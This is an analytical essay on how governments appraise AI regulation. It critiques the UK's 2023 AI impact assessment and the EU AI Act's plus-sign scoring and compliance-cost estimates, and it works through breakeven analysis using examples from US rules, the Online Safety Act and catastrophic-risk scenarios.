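The department published the assessment to accompany a consultation. It wrote that the potential impacts "can not be accurately estimated at this stage", and that it had included the numbers partly to demonstrate its method. It promised better evidence in a final assessment, and one planned source was an experiment on how ranking and recommendation algorithms affect online shoppers. It also planned to track the share of people who had experienced harm from AI, but had no data yet.

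This is a fair defence of the weak numbers but a less convincing one of the missing numbers, because the consultation sought much more detail about costs than about harm. One of its eight questions asked for evidence on the number of firms affected and the range of compliance costs, and another asked about staff numbers and cost per employee at a regulator. The department also asked whether its case for acting covered current and future harms. It did not ask anyone to estimate how much harm each plan would prevent, although a general question invited any other evidence. The draft status also doesn't explain why the summary sheets give totals to the nearest £0.1 million but leave the spaces for low and high estimates empty.

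The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), the government's response to the consultation, accepted that every country would eventually need some mandatory measures, but put off legislation until ministers understood the risks better. Ministers had already begun to set up the central team, and they asked a number of regulators to publish their plans for AI by the end of April 2024. The UK thus began with voluntary principles and part of the preferred plan's central support, a combination that the 2023 assessment had not priced separately. Since a final impact assessment goes to Parliament with the legislation, postponing the legislation also postponed the assessment that was meant to replace the unsupported figures.

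### What the Green Book asks for

The Green Book is the UK government's guidance on appraisal, which means comparing the costs, benefits and risks of different options. It covers regulation as well as public spending. In 2023 the department used *The Green Book (2022)*. The current edition, *The Green Book (2026)*, was updated in February 2026.

It tells analysts to put most effort into pricing the effects most likely to decide between options. In the 2023 assessment, harm reduction was one of only two benefits that set the preferred plan apart from voluntary principles, but the department modelled compliance costs and consumer trust in detail instead. Standard prices already exist for risks to life and health. The UK government explains that leaving the risk of death unvalued "would effectively treat human safety as having zero value". The department listed damage to physical and mental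 health among the risks of AI, but priced none of it. To use the standard prices, it would still have needed to know how many injuries or deaths each plan would prevent.

Under the guidance, value for money is a "balanced judgement" that includes unmonetised effects. A proposal can pass even if its monetised benefits are smaller than its costs, though it should face rigorous scrutiny. The department's preferred plan returned about 9p in monetised benefits for every £1 of cost, so the case for it would have to rest almost entirely on unmonetised benefits.

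To examine that part, the guidance suggests a form of breakeven analysis. Analysts calculate how much the unpriced benefit would have to be worth, called the switching value, and then explain whether past evidence makes that value likely. For the preferred plan, the switching value is £351.1 million over ten years. The 2023 assessment does not discuss whether the avoided harm could plausibly be worth that much.

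Another method, cost-effectiveness analysis, doesn't produce a net total. Analysts price only the costs and compare them with the amount of benefit, such as the number of wrongful rejections avoided per £1 million spent. The government usually assesses defence proposals this way because it can't easily measure the value of peace and security in money, and people don't take the missing figure to mean that defence is a net loss. The same approach would suit AI rules meant to prevent serious harm, although analysts would still need some measure of how much harm each rule prevents.

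The guidance also recommends a summary table that places unmonetised effects next to the money totals, so that decision makers don't reduce the results to a single ratio. For regulations, the table doesn't replace the government's impact assessment template. The 2023 assessment, which followed such a template, gives the preferred plan's net present value, −£351.1 million, near the top of the first page and lists the plan's unmonetised benefits on page 7.

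## The EU AI Act assessment of 2021: scoring options with plus signs

Two years before the UK department published its negative totals, the European Commission compared options for regulating AI without calculating a total. Its *Impact Assessment* (2021) estimated compliance costs in euros but rated the options with plus signs. Preventing harm could therefore raise an option's rating, whereas it counted as zero in the UK totals. But the Commission's final choice depended on how much the options differed, which plus signs don't show.

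### Five options and their scores

Under the mildest option, developers could apply for a voluntary EU label and would face sanctions if they used it without meeting its requirements. Under a sector-by-sector option, the EU would legislate for particular uses of AI as problems arose. The other three options would impose the same mandatory requirements on data, documentation, information for users, human oversight, and accuracy and robustness. One would apply them only to high-risk AI, another would add voluntary codes of conduct for all other AI, and the third would apply them to all AI, from spam filters to software that screens job applicants.

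The Commission compared the options on effectiveness, efficiency, coherence with other EU policies, and proportionality, meaning whether an option goes further than necessary. It split effectiveness into four objectives. On its scale, "0" means the same as the baseline, "+" partially better, "++" better and "+++" much better. The scale has no minus signs, so it can't show that an option would make something worse.

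The table below converts the Commission's written verdicts on the four objectives into plus signs and gives the other verdicts in words.

| Criterion | Voluntary label | Sector-by-sector rules | High-risk rules only | High-risk rules plus codes (preferred) | Rules for all AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and fundamental rights | 0 | + | ++ | ++ | +++ |
| Legal certainty | 0 | + | ++ | ++ | ++ |
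| Governance and enforcement | 0 | + | ++ | ++ | +++ |
| Single market | + | + | ++ | +++ | ++ |
| Efficiency | Cost-effective | Cost-effective | Cost-effective | Cost-effective | Not cost-effective |
| Coherence | Partial | Partial | Full | Full | Full |
| Proportionality | Proportionate | Proportionate | Proportionate | Proportionate | Disproportionate |

One entry takes some interpretation. The Commission wrote that rules for all AI "only effectively achieves" the single-market objective, which most naturally means "++".

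The label scores "0" on safety and rights because the makers of the riskiest systems would not have to apply for it. The Commission thought sector rules would probably limit risks better than a general law wherever they applied, but would leave people unprotected elsewhere. The preferred option gets its extra plus sign on the single market because firms could use the voluntary codes to show that their lower-risk products are trustworthy too. Rules for all AI score lower there because higher costs might lead firms to offer fewer products.

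The three options with mandatory requirements differ only in which systems they cover, so their scores can't show whether a requirement such as human oversight is worth having. The Commission chose the individual requirements separately and dropped several, including an additional fundamental rights impact assessment.

### From hours of work to €3 billion

The Commission's cost estimates are far more detailed than its scores. Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021), in *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, estimated how long firms would spend on each requirement and converted that time into money at €32 an hour, the average wage in the EU's information and communication sector. The €2,763 for data requirements represents about 86 hours of work.

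| Requirement | Cost per AI system | Treatment in the Commission's total |
|---|---|---|
| Data | €2,763 | Included |
| Documentation and traceability | €4,390 | Included |
| Information for users | €3,627 | Included |
| Human oversight | €7,764 | Left out, because it falls on users of AI and recurs |
| Robustness and accuracy | €10,733 | Left out, because firms would do this work anyway |

The three included items total €10,780. The consultants then deducted about 37% for work that firms would do even without a law. They assumed that the best-prepared sector already does half of what the law would require, and they assumed smaller shares for less digital sectors.

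€10,780 × (1 − 0.37) = about €6,800

The European Commission reported this as €6,000 to €7,000, or roughly 4% to 5% of the cost of developing an average AI system. (The exact range is 3.5% to 4.1%.) To get from one system to the whole economy, it applied the percentage to the highest forecast of EU investment in AI in 2025, and then to the share of systems it expected to be high-risk:

€65 billion × 4–5% = about €3 billion for all AI

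€3 billion × 5–15% = about €100 million to €500 million for high-risk AI

The calculation assumes that an average system costs €170,000 to develop. The Commission based this figure on three commercial web pages about the price of AI projects. If the true average were half that, the same investment would pay for twice as many systems, and the compliance bill would double. The 5% to 15% range is also a rough estimate, since legislators had not yet settled the list of high-risk uses.

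Some of the Commission's other choices probably made the costs look too high. It used the top of an investment forecast that ran from €30 billion to €65 billion, and it expected makers of high-risk systems to take more care than average even without a law. It also measured costs against a baseline with no national AI laws, even though it predicted that member states would pass such laws if the EU did nothing. Those laws would have imposed similar or higher costs on firms.

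Verification, meaning proof that a system meets the requirements, is an additional cost. An outside body would charge €3,000 to €7,500 to review one system. The Commission estimated the total at about €100 million for high-risk rules and €1 billion to €3 billion for rules covering all AI. The second estimate assumes an outside review of every AI system. But according to the note to the Commission's scoring table, even rules for all AI would require outside reviews only for safety components of products and for remote biometric identification in public places, such as live facial recognition. If the note is right, verification would cost about as much under rules for all AI as under the preferred option, and the Commission overstated the cost of the broader rules by at least €900 million. The broader rules would still have cost several times more than the preferred option.

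### Criticism of the cost figures

Critics mostly argued that the Commission's figures were too low. DataGuidance's *EU* bulletin on the supporting study reported that compliance would take 17% of AI investment, not 4% to 5%. Both percentages can come from the same estimates. The five requirements in the table cost €29,277 in total, or 17% of €170,000. The Commission got its lower figure by leaving out the two most expensive requirements and deducting about a third from the rest. At 17%, compliance for high-risk systems would cost about €0.6 billion to €1.7 billion.

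The Commission left out the costs of robustness and accuracy as normal business costs, because a firm that sells AI has to make sure its product works anyway. But a requirement that firms already meet prevents very little harm, so an analyst who leaves out its cost for this reason should leave out its benefit too. Yet the Commission credits the accuracy and robustness requirements with reducing risks to fundamental rights.

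Leaving out the cost of human oversight is harder to defend. The Commission itself estimated it at €5,000 to €8,000 a year for each system in use. An employer that used hiring software for five years would pay €25,000 to €40,000, several times the developer's one-off cost, and many employers might use the same product. Keeping users' yearly costs separate from developers' one-off costs makes sense, but the Commission never totalled the costs for users.

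The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, published a much higher estimate. In *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, Mueller also predicted that AI investment would fall by almost 20%, and that a small or medium-sized firm using a high-risk system would face compliance costs of up to €400,000. The €31 billion averages €6.2 billion a year, about ten times the Commission's highest estimate for high-risk rules including verification, though the two aren't strictly comparable because Mueller estimated a cost to the whole economy. Part of any gap for small firms depends on whether they already have a quality management system, a set of documented procedures for controlling how they develop products. The Commission assumed that suppliers of high-risk AI generally have one, and included no cost for setting one up.

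CEPS, the think tank that led the supporting study, responded in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), calling sound assessments of costs and benefits essential to an informed democratic debate. In *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*, Haataja and Bryson criticised the Commission's analysis and commented on the Center for Data Innovation's report, which they attributed to a "high-profile US lobbyist". They looked at costs to individual organisations, including both suppliers and users of AI systems.

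The €31 billion figure was still in use five years later. In *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, Bonefeld-Dahl (2026), who heads the industry association DIGITALEUROPE, called for lighter rules for makers of machinery and medical devices and wrote that there was "no evidence of harm to warrant tight oversight". Supporters of the rules could dispute the €31 billion, but the Commission had given them no figure for the harm the rules would prevent.

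### Two kinds of "not quantifiable"

An annex to the assessment lists four benefits of the preferred option.

| Benefit | Who gains | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer risks to safety and fundamental rights | Citizens | Not quantifiable |
| More beneficial uses of AI | Citizens | Not quantifiable |
| Higher trust and legal certainty | Businesses | Not directly quantifiable |
| Higher uptake of AI | Businesses | Not directly quantifiable |

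The European Commission defined "not quantifiable" as impossible to calculate, and gave the economic value of avoiding infringements of fundamental rights as an example. It used "not directly quantifiable" for benefits that analysts could in theory calculate with much more data or a large number of assumptions. More research could therefore help quantify the second kind of benefit but not the first.

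But the Commission applied the label "not directly quantifiable" too broadly. Its example concerns a value in money, but quantifying only requires a number. In the same document, the Commission planned to have national authorities count serious incidents and breaches of fundamental rights, both in total and as a share of the systems in use and of the citizens concerned. If authorities can count breaches after the law takes effect, analysts can at least try to estimate beforehand how many it will prevent. The label also covers safety, where governments have long had standard prices for deaths and injuries. A lack of data would have made injuries from AI in machinery difficult to estimate in 2021, which is a reason to apply the label to that benefit.

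In the supporting study, Renda and colleagues found strong evidence that some uses of AI can seriously affect every right in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and they described bias and discrimination as perhaps the best-documented risk. They wrote about 50 pages on risks and about 50 on compliance costs, but no chapter estimates how far the proposed rules would reduce the risks.

A footnote in the Commission's assessment cites an estimate by the European Parliament's research service that a common EU framework on AI ethics could add €294.9 billion to GDP by 2030, compared with separate national frameworks. The Commission left this figure, nearly 100 times the €3 billion cost of compliance for all AI, out of its table of benefits. Including it would have made almost any option look worthwhile because of a growth forecast that has little to do with people's rights.

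Commission guidance allows officials to assess a proposal's effects on fundamental rights in words, without pricing them. The checklist they have had for more than a decade covers which rights a proposal affects, whether any of them is absolute, and whether limits on the others are necessary and proportionate. The Commission's broader Better Regulation Guidelines call for numbers where possible. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Quality analysis of European Commission impact assessments* (2025) used criteria from those guidelines to judge assessments published between 2019 and 2024, drawing on 143 earlier appraisals.

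### Ten plus signs against nine

The Commission rejected the option with the most plus signs. Rules covering all AI get a total of 10 across the four objectives, compared with 9 for the preferred option, 8 for high-risk rules without codes, 4 for sector rules and 1 for the label.

Adding up the plus signs is not valid because the scale is ordinal, meaning it ranks the options but doesn't show how far apart they are. The Commission didn't add them up itself, and warned readers to compare them only vertically, presumably meaning one criterion at a time.

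Rules for all AI are one step ahead of the preferred option on safety and rights, one step ahead on enforcement and one step behind on the single market. Call the true values of these steps *a*, *b* and *d*. Rules for all AI do better on the four objectives if:

a + b > d

Adding plus signs amounts to assuming that the three steps are equal. But with the same plus signs, *a* might be tiny if low-risk systems hardly ever hurt anyone, or larger than everything else combined if the Commission had classified some dangerous systems as low-risk.

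The Commission rejected the option of regulating all AI as neither cost-effective nor proportionate. It based both judgments mainly on compliance costs, which had already lowered the option's single-market score, so the same costs counted against it three times.

The verdict on efficiency also gives little information about harm. The Commission compared costs with a commercial benefit, writing that the extra costs were "compensated only to little extent by an increased trust" because most of the additional systems don't depend on customers' trust. On proportionality, it found "no or only small additional benefits" from covering all AI, although it had just rated that option "much more effective" than the baseline on safety and rights, and the preferred option only "more effective". In another chapter, it suggested that the preferred option might protect rights best overall, because a heavy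 burden on all AI could hold back useful tools such as software that detects bias. If so, the preferred option should have scored higher on rights.

The Commission may still have been right to reject strict rules for all AI systems. It estimated that 85% to 95% of them are not high-risk, and strict rules for those systems would plausibly prevent little harm at great expense. But this argument depends on the size of the harms and costs, which the plus signs don't show.

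### Making the weights explicit

Formal multi-criteria analysis deals with part of this problem. Analysts first give each option a numerical score on each criterion, often from 0 for the worst performance to 100 for the best, so that distances have a meaning. They then give each criterion a weight, based on how much the difference between the worst and best performance matters. An option's total is the sum of its scores multiplied by the weights:

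S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Finally, they change the weights to see whether the ranking holds. A rough version for the AI Act could count each plus sign as one point, which assumes that all the steps are equal. The weights below are invented.

| Objective | Equal weights | More weight on the single market |
|---|---|---|
| Safety and fundamental rights | 25% | 20% |
| Legal certainty | 25% | 20% |
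| Governance and enforcement | 25% | 10% |
| Single market | 25% | 50% |
| **Score: preferred option** | **2.25** | **2.5** |
| **Score: rules for all AI** | **2.5** | **2.3** |

The option of regulating all AI wins when the criteria are weighted equally and loses when the single market gets half the weight. On these scores, the preferred option wins only if the single market counts for more than safety, rights and enforcement put together, a weighting few governments would want to defend in public.

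Including cost makes the Commission's choice easier to defend. Suppose cost-effectiveness is a fifth criterion, on which the preferred option scores one point and rules for all AI score none, and the four objectives share the remaining weight equally. The preferred option then comes out ahead if cost-effectiveness has more than 20% of the weight. Many people would accept giving it that much weight, but the Commission published no weights, so readers can't tell whether it gave cost 25% or 80%.

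Even if the weights are published, someone must still decide who chooses them. The Commission received comments on its early outline of the options from 130 organisations and individuals, 83 of which were companies or business associations. More than 90% of those who addressed the law's scope wanted any law to cover only high-risk AI. The weights these respondents would choose might differ a good deal from those that job applicants or benefit claimants would choose.

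A year later, the Commission used multi-criteria analysis to assess rules on compensation for people harmed by AI. Its *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) has an annex of nearly 40 pages on the method. Another annex estimates economic effects using the European market for vacuum cleaners, which is much easier to model than the value of access to justice.

### When plus signs are enough

Qualitative scoring keeps harms in the comparison even when they have no price. Safety and fundamental rights come first among the Commission's objectives, and readers can see at once from the scores that some options protect people better than others. The Commission also defined its symbols, though loosely, and explained each judgment, so critics can dispute its reasons.

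Scores also avoid false precision. The Commission rounded its consultants' cost estimates because giving them to the nearest euro would suggest more accuracy than the method could support. An invented price for dignity would have the same fault, whereas two plus signs at least look like a judgement.

A reader can settle most of the comparison from the scores alone. On every criterion, the preferred option scores at least as high as the label, the sector rules and the rules limited to high-risk systems, and it scores higher than each of them on at least one. Anyone who accepts the individual scores can therefore rule out those three options without weighting the criteria or knowing how much difference one step on the scale represents.

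Plus signs alone don't show whether rules covering all AI would be a better option, because those rules score better on some criteria and worse on others. Extending the requirements to all AI would have cost at least €2.5 billion more in 2025, nearly all of it for systems the Commission considered low-risk. A few pages on what those systems do and how often they harm anyone would have supported its choice better than the plus signs did.

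## Breakeven analysis: how large the benefit would have to be

The European Commission could have used breakeven analysis to compare strict rules for all AI with its preferred option. It would have asked whether the broader rules were likely to prevent at least €2.5 billion more harm in 2025, enough to cover their extra cost.

The 2003 edition of Circular A-4 tells US agencies to use this method when unpriced benefits are likely to be important. In the simplest version, the analyst divides the net monetised cost by the value of preventing one case of harm:

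N = (C − B) ÷ v

Breakeven analysis divides a rule's net cost (its monetised costs minus its monetised benefits) by the value of preventing one case of harm. The result is the number of cases the rule must prevent to break even. Suppose a testing rule for hiring software has a net cost of £10 million a year, and each wrongful rejection does £2,000 of damage (both figures are invented). The rule breaks even if it prevents 5,000 wrongful rejections a year. Someone then has to judge whether it is likely to prevent that many.

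An analyst who knows the number of cases but not their value can solve for v. Legal Planet's *Quantifying the Immeasurable* (2022) gives an example that ends with the question of whether saving a sea otter is worth at least $5,000. If the analyst knows the total harm, H, but not how much of it the rule would prevent, the share it must prevent is (C − B) ÷ H. Analysts can also solve for a probability, as US security agencies do for terrorist attacks. Each version can solve for only one unknown.

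### Floors, ceilings and comparisons

Sunstein found that US agencies often used breakeven analysis but that hardly anyone had examined how it worked. He mainly advises agencies to look for a lower or upper bound on the unpriced benefit. If a rule has a net cost of $200 million and its unpriced benefit is certainly worth at least that much, the agency can go ahead without knowing whether the true value is $300 million or $3 billion. If even the highest believable value is below $200 million, the agency should not go ahead.

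In his example, a rule on water pollution costs $200 million. If it slightly improves 20 small lakes, it costs $10 million per lake, which is hard to defend. If it greatly improves 200,000 lakes and rivers, some of them very large, it costs $1,000 for each one and looks reasonable. An agency can make both judgements without putting a price on clean water.

When there is no obvious floor or ceiling, Sunstein suggests comparing the harm with others that already have a price. The $9 million value of a statistical life is a natural ceiling for injuries short of death. The US Environmental Protection Agency has valued a non-fatal heart attack at $100,000 to $200,000 and an emergency visit for asthma at $430. If a rule on hiring software broke even only when each wrongful rejection was valued at $1 million, justifying the rule would mean counting one lost job opportunity at least as much as five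 non-fatal heart attacks.

When none of this helps, the agency can state the assumptions under which the rule would be worth its cost, which Sunstein calls a conditional justification. He concedes that this may not settle whether to proceed. But critics can then see which assumptions to dispute, and later reviewers can see what to measure.

### Prison rape and rear-view cameras

In 2012 the US Department of Justice issued a rule to reduce rape in prisons, at a cost of $468.5 million a year. It valued preventing the most serious abuse at $310,000 to $480,000 for an adult victim and $675,000 for a juvenile. It calculated that the rule would break even if it reduced the number of victims by 1,671 a year, less than 1% of the total, but did not estimate how many assaults the rule would prevent. The breakeven figure implies an average value of about $280,000 per victim, which is lower than the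 values for the most serious abuse, presumably because some of the abuse was less serious.

Sunstein approves of the approach but thinks the department should have explained why it expected the rule to prevent at least 1,671 cases. He also criticises one source for the values, a survey that asked people what they would pay to prevent rapes in general rather than to reduce their own risk. The missing evidence that the rule would work is a bigger weakness than the values, because even if the department had overvalued each case tenfold, the rule would break even by preventing less than 10% of cases.

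The US Department of Transportation did no formal breakeven analysis for its 2014 rule on rear-view cameras, whose monetised benefits fell about $200 million short of its costs. Sunstein tried one afterwards. He cites research suggesting that parents value a young child's life at $18 million, twice the standard figure, which would add $45 million to the benefits. That leaves $155 million to find. He then suggests that easier driving and parking is worth at least $30 per car. At that value, the rule breaks even if it puts cameras in about 5.2 million cars that would otherwise lack them. (Sunstein's draft multiplies $30 by 60,000 cars and gets $180 million, but the correct product is $1.8 million.)

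Five million cars is plausible in a country where people buy more than 12 million a year. But the $30 is not a reliable minimum, because a camera would have cost about $45 for many cars and many buyers had not chosen to pay for one. Sunstein replies that drivers may discover how useful a camera is only once they have it. Either way, most of the missing benefit in his calculation comes from easier parking, although the main reason for the rule was to stop drivers from killing children.

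### How much discrimination the UK's AI plans would have to prevent

The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology did not work out breakeven points for its three AI plans in 2023, but most of the inputs are in its assessment. The calculations below use its figures but are not its own. The first step is to spread each plan's net cost evenly over ten years at the department's 3.5% discount rate. For the preferred plan, a legal duty on regulators:

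£351.1 million × 0.035 ÷ (1 − 1.035⁻¹⁰) = about £42 million a year

By the same formula, the central AI regulator's net cost of £7,510.1 million comes to about £903 million a year. The next step is to take the £127 billion cost of workplace discrimination and the department's hypothetical assumption that AI causes 1% of it, which gives £1.27 billion of harm:

Legal duty: £42 million ÷ £1.27 billion = about 3%

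Central regulator: £903 million ÷ £1.27 billion = about 71%

The legal duty would therefore break even by preventing about 3% of the workplace discrimination that AI causes, and the central regulator by preventing about 71%. Treating the £127 billion as a yearly cost is an assumption, because the department gave no time period. The calculation also leaves out all other harms, so a plan that reduced those too could break even while preventing less discrimination.

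A 3% reduction is a low threshold. In its own scenario, the department assumed 10%, which would cover the cost of the legal duty three times over. But a low threshold is not evidence that the rule will reach it. The duty would not bind employers directly, so they might keep using the same software in the same way.

The thresholds also depend on the hypothetical 1%.

| Share of workplace discrimination that AI causes | Legal duty breaks even by preventing | Central regulator breaks even by preventing |
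|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 33% of it | More than all of it |
| 1% | 3% of it | 71% of it |
| 5% | 0.7% of it | 14% of it |

The first row supports a conclusion without any estimate of how effective the regulator would be, because no regulator can prevent more than 100% of a harm. If AI causes less than about 0.7% of workplace discrimination, the central regulator can't justify its cost by reducing that harm alone, even if it prevents every case that AI causes. It would also have to prevent other harms, such as injuries or privacy violations.

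An analyst can also start from the value of one case, using tribunal awards for injury to feelings. The 2018 awards suit this calculation better than today's because the department's costs are in 2019 prices.

| Value per case | Cases a year: legal duty | Cases a year: central regulator |
|---|---|---|
| £900 (bottom of the lower band) | 47,000 | 1 million |
| £8,600 (top of the lower band) | 4,900 | 105,000 |
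| £42,900 (top of the upper band) | 980 | 21,000 |

The department estimated that about 432,000 UK businesses used AI. At £8,600 per case, the legal duty would have to prevent one case a year for every 88 of these businesses, and the central regulator one for every four. Many of the businesses presumably use AI for tasks such as sales forecasting, where discrimination is unlikely, so each option would have to prevent more cases per relevant business. Adding lost wages to the awards would reduce the number of cases needed.

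### Choosing between two plans that both break even

Breakeven points can't show which of two plans is better. Suppose the legal duty prevented 10% of AI discrimination and the central regulator 75%. Both would pass:

Legal duty: £127 million − £42 million = £85 million a year

Central regulator: £953 million − £903 million = £50 million a year

The central regulator would prevent far more discrimination, but the legal duty would have the larger net benefit. To compare them properly, the analyst has to calculate an incremental breakeven point, which is the extra harm that the dearer plan must prevent to justify its extra cost:

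(£903 million − £42 million) ÷ £1.27 billion = about 68%

The central regulator is better only if it prevents at least 68 percentage points more of the discrimination than the legal duty does. In this example the difference is 65 points, so the legal duty is narrowly better. Between the legal duty and voluntary principles, the breakeven difference is less than 2 percentage points. The department's choice between those two plans therefore depended on a small difference in effect, which "Low" and "Medium" ratings can't show.

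### The Online Safety Act

The UK government has used breakeven analysis for a related law, the Online Safety Act 2023, which requires social media platforms and search engines to protect users from illegal content, and children from other harmful content as well. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *The Online Safety Act* (2024), an impact assessment published after the law passed, puts the law's cost at £2.97 billion over ten years. It states that the law would break even if it reduced a selected set of online harms by 1.3% (range 0.9% to 1.7%), a benefit of about £345 million a year.

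To calculate this percentage, the department needed a money value for the total harm. It priced seven kinds: child sexual abuse involving physical contact, modern slavery, hate crime, illegal drug sales, cyberstalking, fraud and cyberbullying. For cyberbullying, it assumed that 37% of the roughly 912,000 child victims a year become depressed. It then priced each case from the loss in quality of life (14.5%), the length of the depression (two months) and the value of a year in full health:

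0.145 × 0.167 × £71,385 = £1,728

For about 337,000 depressed children, that comes to roughly £580 million a year. The department could have tried something similar for AI's effects on mental health. The department then in charge of online safety had already used the breakeven method in early 2022, a year before the AI assessment came out.

The department wrote that it had made "no attempt" to estimate how much harm the law would prevent. It calculated that benefits would be 2.3 times costs if harm fell by 3%, and 3.8 times costs if harm fell by 5%. But these ratios are the assumed reductions divided by the 1.3% threshold, so they aren't evidence that harm will fall by either amount.

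The single threshold also hides a problem with combining several harms. A 1.3% reduction in the total could come from a small fall in all seven or a large fall in one. If the law reduced only child sexual abuse involving physical contact, which the department valued at £7.63 billion over ten years where it had an online element, it would have to prevent far more than 1.3%:

£2.97 billion ÷ £7.63 billion = about 39%

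Someone who doubts that the law will affect fraud or stalking therefore can't use the 1.3% threshold. They need a separate one for the harms they think the law will reduce.

The department called its approach very conservative and thought the real threshold was probably much lower, because it had left out harms such as terrorism, where it could find no way to estimate how the law would affect the number of attacks. But the law may be unable to prevent some of the harm the department did include. It counted 19% of child sexual abuse involving physical contact because police had recorded an online element in that share of offences. The police records don't show whether the abuser would have found the child without the internet. If half of the total harm would have happened without the internet, the law would have to prevent 2.6% of the rest to break even.

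### A falling threshold and other flattering units

The share of online harms that the Online Safety Act must prevent to break even has fallen over time. The UK government's *The Online Safety Bill*, the assessment of the draft law, put it at 3.1%. It was 2.1% in 2022. The government's *Potential impact of the Online Safety Bill* (2024), a summary page for the latest assessment, puts it at "just 1.3%".

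The share of harm that the law must prevent to break even fell between 2022 and 2024, although the law's estimated cost rose. *The Online Safety Act 2023* (2024), the Regulatory Policy Committee's opinion on the assessment, explains that the share fell because the estimate of total harm over ten years rose from £135 billion to £254 billion, mainly because cyberstalking was estimated to be much more common. In money, the benefit needed to break even rose from about £201 million a year for the draft law to £345 million. If stalking really is more common, a law that prevents a fixed share of it does become more valuable. But the new estimate is no reason to think that platforms will prevent a larger share of it.

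The RPC also wanted the department to rely less on reductions in existing crimes, and to explain why it preferred this law to a narrower version that cost about 20% less. If that cost difference still held, the wider law would have to prevent at least 0.26 percentage points more harm than the narrower one (a fifth of 1.3%) to justify its extra cost. The assessment contains no such comparison.

An analyst can also make a threshold look small by dividing the cost into tiny units. When the US Department of Justice required more accessible toilets in 2010, part of the rule had a net cost of $32.6 million a year. The department divided this by 677 million visits a year and found that that part would break even if disabled people valued safety, independence and freedom from humiliation at just under 5 cents a visit. For another type of toilet room, which fewer people would use, the figure was about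 $2.20.

Nearly everyone would agree that avoiding humiliation is worth 5 cents. Sunstein points out that a small cost per visit, such as the $2.20, can mislead. An employee who uses the toilet twice a day for 300 days a year makes 600 visits, which at $2 each comes to $1,200 a year. That may still be worth paying, but it is a more serious question than whether to spend $2.

The same trick would work for AI. The UK's central regulator would cost about £903 million a year, which is roughly 4p a day for each person in the country or about £2,100 a year for each business that uses AI. A fair assessment would give the yearly total and more than one breakdown, including the cost for each person the rule is meant to protect.

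### Whether agencies should guess instead

Masur and Posner (2016), in *Unquantified Benefits and the Problem of Regulation Under Uncertainty*, want agencies to go further and estimate the missing benefit, even if they have to guess. They examined 106 major US rules from 2010 to 2013 and found that agencies had fully quantified the costs and benefits of only two. In fiscal year 2023, 11 of 30 major rules still "did not quantify either costs or benefits", according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Managing Uncertainty in Benefit-Cost Analysis*.

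Masur and Posner argue that when agencies appeal to unquantified benefits, they may adopt rules that do more harm than good, or rules that are too weak. Breakeven analysis doesn't remove this danger, since an agency can publish a threshold and then declare that the rule will meet it. Masur and Posner would have agency staff estimate the likely effect from experience, publish the estimate, and revise it as evidence comes in. Agencies would also have to use consistent estimates, so that one agency could not value a harm at ten times the figure another uses.

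One of Masur and Posner's examples is a 2010 rule on the safety of deepwater oil drilling. The US Department of the Interior knew of one catastrophic spill in 4,123 wells, and of a Canadian study on how much similar safety measures reduced risk. Yet it estimated neither the reduction in risk nor the value of preventing a spill. BP's costs from its 2010 spill had reached $42.2 billion by early 2013, which Masur and Posner consider a reasonable estimate of the total damage. With a figure like that and a rough guess at the reduction in risk, the department could have estimated a benefit.

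They are also suspicious of agencies that cite dignity or fairness as a reason not to calculate anything. In 2011 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission widened the group of disabled workers who could claim adjustments at work. It expected some of these workers to become more productive and stay longer in their jobs. One commenter cited research that put the gain at $1,000 to $5,500 per worker, but the commission left this gain out of its calculations. If an agency prices what it can before doing a breakeven analysis, the unpriced benefit doesn't have to be as large to justify the rule's cost.

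Sunstein had already answered a similar objection in 2014. He accepted that breakeven analysis may give an agency little help in deciding when it knows almost nothing about a rule's effect. But he argued that the method at least shows what information is missing, and that an agency shouldn't pretend to know more than it does. *Financial Regulation and Cost-Benefit Analysis*, an essay in the *Yale Law Journal*, likewise recommends the method to financial regulators with serious gaps in their knowledge. If an agency publishes a guess instead, readers may also treat it as a finding.

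But judging whether a threshold is plausible already involves a guess, so it seems better to publish the guess, preferably as a range. Suppose officials thought the UK's legal duty would prevent between 1% and 10% of the workplace discrimination that AI causes. The 3% threshold falls within that range, so better evidence could change the decision and might be worth paying for. If they thought the central regulator would prevent between 10% and 50%, they would not need a more precise estimate, because the whole range is below its 71% threshold. They would do better to find out whether AI really causes only 1% of workplace discrimination, and what other harms the regulator would prevent.

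## Catastrophic risks whose probability is unknown

When a government writes an AI rule to prevent a catastrophe, its analysts may know roughly how much damage the catastrophe would do but not how likely it is. They can then use breakeven analysis to calculate the probability at which the rule's expected benefits would equal its costs. Gibson and Tang consider this method, among others, for AI rules that address near-existential risks.

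### From expected loss to a breakeven probability

The expected loss from a catastrophe is its probability, p, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. If a rule lowers the probability by Δp, its expected benefit is Δp × L. It breaks even when that benefit equals its cost, C:

Δp = C ÷ L

A hypothetical rule costs $1 billion and is meant to stop terrorists from using AI to make a pathogen that would kill one million Americans. The Department of Transportation now values a statistical life at $14.2 million in 2025 prices, in an update to its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021).

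L = 1 million × $14.2 million = $14.2 trillion

Δp = $1 billion ÷ $14.2 trillion = about 1 in 14,200

The rule's benefits equal its costs if it lowers the chance of the attack by 0.007 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.993%. The true threshold is lower because the calculation leaves out injuries and economic damage.

A price for small risks can still be used to value a million deaths here because the rule changes each person's risk only slightly. Spread over 330 million Americans, the rule costs about $3 per person and lowers each person's risk of death by about 1 in 4.7 million. The price becomes doubtful when the change in risk is large. By the same method, removing a 1% chance that everyone dies would be worth $142,000 per person, more than most people earn in a year. The Office of Management and Budget warned in 2023 that the value of a statistical life does not apply to very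 large reductions in individual risk.

### How the threshold moves

The table below changes one assumption at a time. The low and high values of a statistical life come from *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026), which lists the figures the US health department uses.

| Change to the example | Required cut in probability |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 14,200 |
| 10,000 deaths | 1 in 142 |
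| 330 million deaths (the whole US population) | 1 in 4.7 million |
| $6.6 million per statistical life | 1 in 6,600 |
| $21.5 million per statistical life | 1 in 21,500 |
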